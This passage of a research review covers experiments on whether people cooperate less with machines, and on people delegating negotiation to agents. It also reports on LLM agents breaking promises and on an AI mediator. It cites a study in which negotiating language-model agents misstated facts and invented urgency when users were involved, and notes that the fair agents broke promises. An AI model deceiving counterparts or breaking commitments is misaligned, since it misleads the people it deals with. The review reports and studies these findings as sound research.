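| Counterpart's displays | Face from a different culture | Face from the participant's culture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| Neutral | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| Competitive | 29.3% | 29.0% |

When their counterpart's face was from a different culture, people cooperated in 41.2% of rounds with humans and 34.5% with machines. This gap appeared when the face's emotional displays were competitive or neutral, but was not significant when they were cooperative. When the face was from their own culture, people did not cooperate less with machines, whatever emotion it showed. The pattern was similar in both countries.

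De Melo and Terada conclude that a shared culture and cooperative emotion can each overcome the bias. They also report that, with neutral displays, people tended to cooperate more with humans from the other culture than with humans from their own, perhaps to avoid seeming prejudiced. Some of the penalty may therefore come from extra kindness that people showed foreign humans but not foreign machines.

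An earlier experiment produced nearly the opposite result. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (2018), De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues had 281 people on Mechanical Turk play three rounds with each of 18 counterparts. The software made each participant's first two choices so that the relevant expressions would appear, and the participant made only the third. People again cooperated more after cooperative displays. But they favored humans over agents when the displays were cooperative or neutral, and showed no such preference when the displays were competitive.

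Differences in design may explain some of this conflict. In the 2018 experiment, each participant met humans and agents in quick succession and could compare them, whereas in the 2019 experiment each spent 20 rounds with a single counterpart and could learn that cooperation was beneficial. In both experiments, cooperative emotion made people more willing to cooperate with machines, but it is much less certain whether it makes them as willing as they are with humans.

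### An angry robot and a sad one

Nearly all of this work used faces on a screen. In *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots* (2022), Hsieh and Cross tested physical robots instead at the University of Glasgow. Their study was a registered report, meaning they submitted their hypotheses and analysis plan to a journal before collecting the data. Sixty people played the prisoner's dilemma with Cozmo, a toy-sized robot with a lifting arm and a small screen for a face.

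Participants first played ten rounds with a robot that showed no emotion, which gave a baseline for how cooperative each person was. They then played 15 rounds with each of two other robots. When a participant kept the coins after the robot had offered to share, one robot banged its arm on the table to show anger, while the other sighed and lowered its head. To raise the stakes, the experimenters told participants that the losing robot would have its memory erased.

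Hsieh and Cross expected sadness to make cooperative people more cooperative and competitive people more competitive, and anger to do the reverse. They found no sign of this. People cooperated in 37.1% of rounds at baseline, 30.3% with the sad robot and 24.8% with the angry one, and the difference between the two emotions was not significant. Only a person's baseline behavior predicted how much they cooperated later.

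The result is weaker evidence against emotional displays than it may seem, because both robots showed happiness after mutual cooperation and differed only in how they reacted to betrayal. Neither robot gloated after exploiting a participant, although the contrast between gloating and regret was central to de Melo's experiments. Hsieh and Cross also did not compare the robots with human counterparts, so they did not test whether emotion removes the machine penalty.

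Many participants also missed the robot's emotional signals. When asked afterwards, only 67% correctly described the angry robot and 52% the sad one. The study was planned for up to 180 participants, but a rule set in advance stopped it at 60 because the predicted interaction turned out to be so close to zero. That result was a sound reason to abandon the hypothesis about personality, but stopping early left the simple comparison of anger and sadness less settled (p = .058, against a required .022).

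The drop in cooperation from the baseline is also hard to interpret because the robot without emotion always came first. People may have cooperated less because of the emotional displays or because they had grown used to the game. Either way, the robot's protests after being cheated did not restore cooperation.

### Language models that act fairly

Scripted agents could smile or frown, but most could not discuss what to do next. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could, using the language model GPT-4. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, each player sent two free-text messages to the other. Players could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding.

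Some students played with other students, and the rest played with agents that had one of three personas. The selfish agent sought the most for itself, the cooperative agent sought the best joint result, and the fair agent balanced both sides' interests with a slight preference for its own. The prompts did not tell the agents which move to make. The main results come from students who knew whether their partners were humans or machines.

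Students cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other students, and the difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = −0.11) was not significant. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents (by about half a standard deviation) and selfish agents (by almost a full one).

People had good reason to be wary of the selfish agents, which mostly defected. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises, and students rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. Yet the students cooperated less with these agents than with humans. This matches Karpus and colleagues' finding that people will exploit a machine they fully expect to cooperate.

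Fair agents occasionally broke a promise, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Across the three personas, people cooperated most with agents that did so now and then. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents resemble people in being willing to cooperate, but not unconditionally. They acknowledge that the link between occasional broken promises and cooperation is a correlation. The personas also differed in other ways, so the finding doesn't show that an agent would gain by breaking promises at random.

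Students thought fair agents had about the same capacity to act as humans did, but less capacity to feel. A machine can therefore receive human levels of cooperation without seeming to feel as much as a human does, which does not fit well with the theory that links the penalty to missing feelings. The strongest predictor of students' cooperation was how much they expected other participants in their position to cooperate, and those expectations were highest with fair agents.

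Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students, but some of the penalty for being a machine remained. They reached more agreements to cooperate with the agents, but also broke more of them.

Wang and colleagues also simulated the game with three models newer than GPT-4: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fair agents built on each of them sometimes broke agreements too. No people took part, so these simulations show only that the agents' behavior was not limited to one model.

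### Scripts behind the human faces

In the older USC experiments, the supposed human was usually a script as well. The researchers faked waiting rooms and servers that matched players, and revealed the deception afterwards. The advantage of this method is that when the "human" and the "machine" follow identical rules, any difference in how participants treat them must come from what participants believe about them.

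The method works only if participants believe what they are told about whether their counterpart is a person or a program. In the experiment on joy and guilt, they rated supposed humans at 4.9 and agents at 4.1 on a 7-point scale of human-likeness. That is a modest gap between a person and a program, and if many participants had doubts, the experiment would have underestimated the machine penalty. A tit-for-tat script is also a poor stand-in for either kind of counterpart, since it cannot explain a move, apologize in words or change its plan.

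Wang and colleagues used real people and responsive agents, so the partners' behavior varied along with their identity. If fair agents cooperated more often than students did, the agents may have needed to be better partners to be treated the same way. The researchers also ran the experiment telling students only that they might meet humans or machines, not which they were playing. The main results were the same, which suggests that in this game an agent's behavior mattered more than whether it was identified as a machine.

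## When the machine represents people or mediates between them

A machine can also represent someone, bargaining or making decisions on that person's instructions. De Melo, Gratch and Stacy Marsella of Northeastern University argue that people behave more fairly through such a machine than in person, because they have to decide in advance what it should do.

### Deciding ahead of time

Their largest study, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), concerned self-driving cars. Participants chose between running the air conditioning for comfort and leaving it off for the environment. Some decided as they drove, while others programmed a vehicle to decide for them. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, those who programmed the vehicle were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning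 off, whether they considered themselves selfish or selfless.

Further experiments brought the total to 1,225 volunteers and produced the same result, even in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars. De Melo and his coauthors conclude that programming makes the short-term reward less salient, so people give more weight to the common good. However, the volunteers took part on computers, and the short-term reward may be more tempting to someone in a hot car.

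In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says the team was surprised because research on human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness. People feel less responsible for what someone else does on their behalf, and others blame them less for it. For example, consumers are less angry when a drug company raises a price through an intermediary than when it does so directly.

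De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented*, had already reported a similar pattern in four experiments on Mechanical Turk. Participants either acted for themselves or programmed an agent by filling in a form. In three of the experiments they played the ultimatum game and a variant called the impunity game. In the variant, the first player keeps their share even if the second player refuses the offer, so a refusal is only a protest. The figures for these three experiments combine both games:

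| What the participants did | Participants | Measure | Acting directly | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made offers | 197 | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Answered unfair offers | 198 | Offers accepted | 62% | 39% |
| Answered unfair offers, with an extra group | 300 | Offers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Bargained with a tough counterpart | 96 | Negotiations ending in a deal | 44% | 23% |

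People who made offers were slightly more generous when they acted through an agent. They offered fewer tickets to agents (6.34) than to humans (7.27), although the researchers had told them that each agent was playing for another participant. In some earlier experiments, people may have given machines less because nobody would collect the winnings, but that can't explain the difference here.

The unfair offers were for 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. People who programmed an agent refused more of them, even though they felt more distant from their counterpart, which researchers usually associate with less concern for fairness. The extra group in the larger experiment had no agent but also stated in advance how they would answer every possible offer, a procedure economists call the strategy method. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost the same share as people with an agent, which suggests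 that planning ahead, rather than the agent, changed people's answers.

In the bargaining experiment, participants sold mobile phones and negotiated the price, warranty and financing. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to them, but the counterpart's scripted offers never exceeded 160. People with an agent lowered their demands by an average of 80 points, compared with 266 for those who bargained directly. De Melo and colleagues interpret this as a stronger insistence on fairness. It could equally be toughness, because nobody faced a fair counterpart. The form for programming the agent also included example offers worth up to 470 points, which may have raised people's expectations. Their firmness lost them lottery tickets, since participants who reached no deal received none.

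Delegation also increased cooperation in a 2022 experiment by another group. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which participants contribute to a common fund to avert a shared risk. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when their members let agents play for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less.

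### Asking an agent to deceive

A fair division is only part of what people may want from a representative. They may also want it to bluff. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, measured this with a questionnaire that lists 17 negotiating tactics. People rate each tactic from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The tactics fall into five groups, shown here with the average ratings from the first study:

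| Group | Tactics | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | 3 | Opening with a demand far above what one hopes to get | 5.18 |
| Withholding information | 3 | Hiding one's real bottom line | 5.09 |
| Positive emotion | 4 | Seeming to care about the other side's welfare | 4.87 |
| Misrepresentation | 3 | Misstating one's goals and interests | 3.69 |
| Negative emotion | 4 | Expressing anger to win concessions | 3.40 |

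The researchers combined withholding, misrepresentation and negative emotion into a deception score. The score covers both outright lies, such as the one LyingAgent told in the competition, and the common practice of keeping one's bottom line secret. People approved of secrecy much more than of lying, so a middling score does not mean they were comfortable with lies.

In Study 1, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house or a car. Those who imagined programming an agent to negotiate approved of deception more than those who imagined negotiating themselves (4.17 versus 3.86). The difference is about a quarter of the typical spread between people. It came mainly from less experienced negotiators, who approved of deception more when programming an agent, while experienced negotiators approved of it about equally in both cases.

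In Study 2, with 173 people, the difference was similar in size (4.00 against 3.74) but not significant in the smaller sample. Participants also reported how pleasant their past negotiations had been. Bad experiences were associated with more approval of deception only after the researchers adjusted for how much negotiating experience people had.

Study 3 measured whether a new negotiating experience changed how people programmed an agent. The 190 participants used the questionnaire to program an agent that they expected to negotiate for them. They then spent ten minutes on IAGO bargaining with what they believed was another participant's agent, and filled in the questionnaire again. Two of the four possible opponents, Pinocchio and its rude counterpart Grumpy, were fair. The other two, one polite and one rude, opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly. None of the four lied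 or refused to answer questions about its preferences.

The tough agents earned 36.6 points on average and the fair ones 32.0. Rudeness made no significant difference to either side's points, unlike in the 2017 experiment, where nasty agents had gained a larger lead. Nor did it reliably change people's approval of deception. What mattered was how hard the agent bargained:

| Opponent | Approval before | Approval after | Change |
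|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.10 | 4.32 | +0.22, not significant (p = .16) |
| Fair | 4.30 | 3.99 | −0.31, significant (p = .03) |

Approval moved in significantly different directions in the two groups (p = .02), but the clearest change was the fall after a fair opponent. Mell and colleagues emphasize the rise after a tough opponent and write that their participants became more vicious, but average approval across all 190 people was about 4.2 both before and after. The study offers better evidence that a fair opponent makes people more scrupulous than that a tough one makes them less so. The 2019 vehicle study also found that personal experience influenced how people programmed their machines.

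### Whether the two findings conflict

Mell and colleagues say their results challenge the claim that people act more fairly through representatives. They point out that de Melo's participants specified an answer to every possible offer, while the questionnaire asked about general tactics. Spelling out each answer may draw attention to fairness, and a general tactic may be easier to excuse. If thinking in broad terms were enough to make people fairer, as de Melo and colleagues suggest, the questionnaire should have done so too.

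The timing of the decisions offers another explanation. In the ultimatum and impunity games, people who planned ahead without an agent behaved like those who programmed one. In Mell's Study 1, both groups chose their tactics ahead of time, so planning cannot explain the difference between them. The remaining difference is that one group would have an agent do the deceiving. Planning ahead may make people fairer, and delegating deception to an agent may make them more tolerant of it. This remains a conjecture because neither research team varied both factors in one experiment about deception.

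The studies also measured different things. De Melo's participants made choices that affected their chance of winning money, whereas the participants in Study 1 only said what they would approve of in an imaginary deal. A person can want an even split and still be willing to bluff to get it. In the one experiment where de Melo's participants had to bargain, they too made their agents tougher.

All these participants instructed their agents before the negotiation began, but users of language models can keep talking to an agent while it works. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between language-model agents and found that a simulated user's involvement raised the payout of that user's agent by 13.7% on average. User involvement also roughly doubled the rate at which agents misstated facts, invented urgency or offered terms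 outside the negotiation, and this behavior persisted even when the user sent only neutral messages.

### Anger in disputes

Gratch's recent work with James Hale of USC concerns disputes, which begin when one side makes a claim and the other rejects it. A buyer who dislikes one car dealer can go to another, but the parties to a dispute are already tied to each other. Anger can win concessions in ordinary deal-making, but in a dispute it tends to provoke more anger.

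*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) collects free-text disputes involving 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries. Jeanne Brett, a dispute-resolution expert at Northwestern University, helped design the scenario. A buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate over the refund, the two reviews and who should apologize, and after eight messages either can walk away.

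IAGO experiments usually assign each item a value, but here participants set their own priorities by dividing 100 points among four goals. Their bonus depended on achieving the goals they had rated highly. The researchers calculated the integrative potential of each dispute from the two sides' lists of points, *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller:

IP = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (|*b*| |*s*|)

The fraction measures how much the lists differ. If both sides divide their points the same way, it is 0. If the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about the buyer's review, it is 1, and both can get everything they want.

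Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analyzed 2,025 of these disputes between humans. About 19% ended without agreement, compared with 3% in a similar collection of ordinary negotiations. The rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most self-reported frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o estimate the emotions in each message, using the earlier conversation as context. Its anger ratings correlated more strongly with participants' own reports of frustration (.54) than an older program's did (.29). The older program scored each message in isolation and labeled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy.

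GPT-4o's emotion ratings explained more than 40% of the variation in some measures of how people felt about the outcome, compared with about 5% in earlier work on ordinary negotiations. Rakshit and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the greater role of emotion in disputes, but the older work also used the weaker program. Emotion and outcome were correlated, but this does not establish that calming people would help them settle.

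### An AI mediator

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) added mediators to the jersey dispute. They recruited 164 US residents to play the seller and another 50 people to serve as mediators. GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator.

All mediators received nearly the same instructions. They were to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if the conversation became hostile, reached a deadlock or ran into a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand. They could also see how each side had divided its 100 points. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need for an intervention from 1 to 10 after every message. If the rating exceeded 7, the full GPT-5 wrote the intervention.

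| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Chances to intervene used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | None |

The AI mediator had the lowest rate of failure, but the differences between the three groups were not significant (p = .53). With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. More than half the disputes without a mediator failed, compared with 19% of the disputes between humans in KODIS. The bonus rules do not explain this difference, because sellers who walked away lost their whole bonus, while KODIS participants who did so still received part of theirs. The AI buyer may have been a more difficult opponent than a person, so the results may not apply to disputes between two humans.

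To measure emotion, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. Anger, fear and sadness together fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the AI mediator stepped in, but did not fall significantly with human mediators. For the disputes without a mediator, the small GPT-5 model marked where it would have intervened, and negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points either. These disputes are a useful comparison because mediators tend to step in when people are upset, and some of those people would calm down anyway.

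The emotion ratings are a weakness of the study. Hale and Gratch checked the ratings of 50 messages against human judgments and found moderate agreement on anger (a correlation of .58), but almost none on sadness (.10) or fear (.03). For anger alone, the difference between the three groups was not quite significant (p = .07). Judging by the combined score, the sellers probably did become less negative after the AI's messages, but the evidence that they became less angry is weaker. Compassion and joy also rose after the AI's messages, but the rise did not differ significantly between the three groups.

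The AI mediator may also have helped the two sides find better deals. When integrative potential was high, disputes with an AI mediator produced more joint points than those with a human one, though this result just missed significance (p = .056). The same pattern was significant for the seller's own points (p = .04). A failed dispute counted as zero points, so some of the advantage could come from reaching more agreements rather than finding better trades. Hale and Gratch also excluded unmediated disputes from this analysis, so it does not show that an AI mediator creates more value than no mediator.

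High integrative potential may have been uncommon as well. The AI buyer always assigned 57 of its 100 points to the refund, which was also the sellers' most important issue on average. A seller with average priorities would have had an integrative potential of only about 0.08 with this buyer.

The clearest difference between the mediators was that the AI proposed specific terms, while the humans rarely did, even though they had the same information about the parties' priorities. In one dispute, the AI asked whether the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. A human mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. The human mediators were online workers with a short page of instructions, and trained mediators might have done much better.

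Mediators disagree about how far to go in suggesting solutions, since many believe the parties should reach their own settlement. The AI was told to be neutral and to guide the parties toward a voluntary agreement, but it sometimes proposed terms outside the issues in dispute, such as store credit. Hale and Gratch warn that an AI mediator must not impose a solution, and that bias from its training text could make it favor one side.
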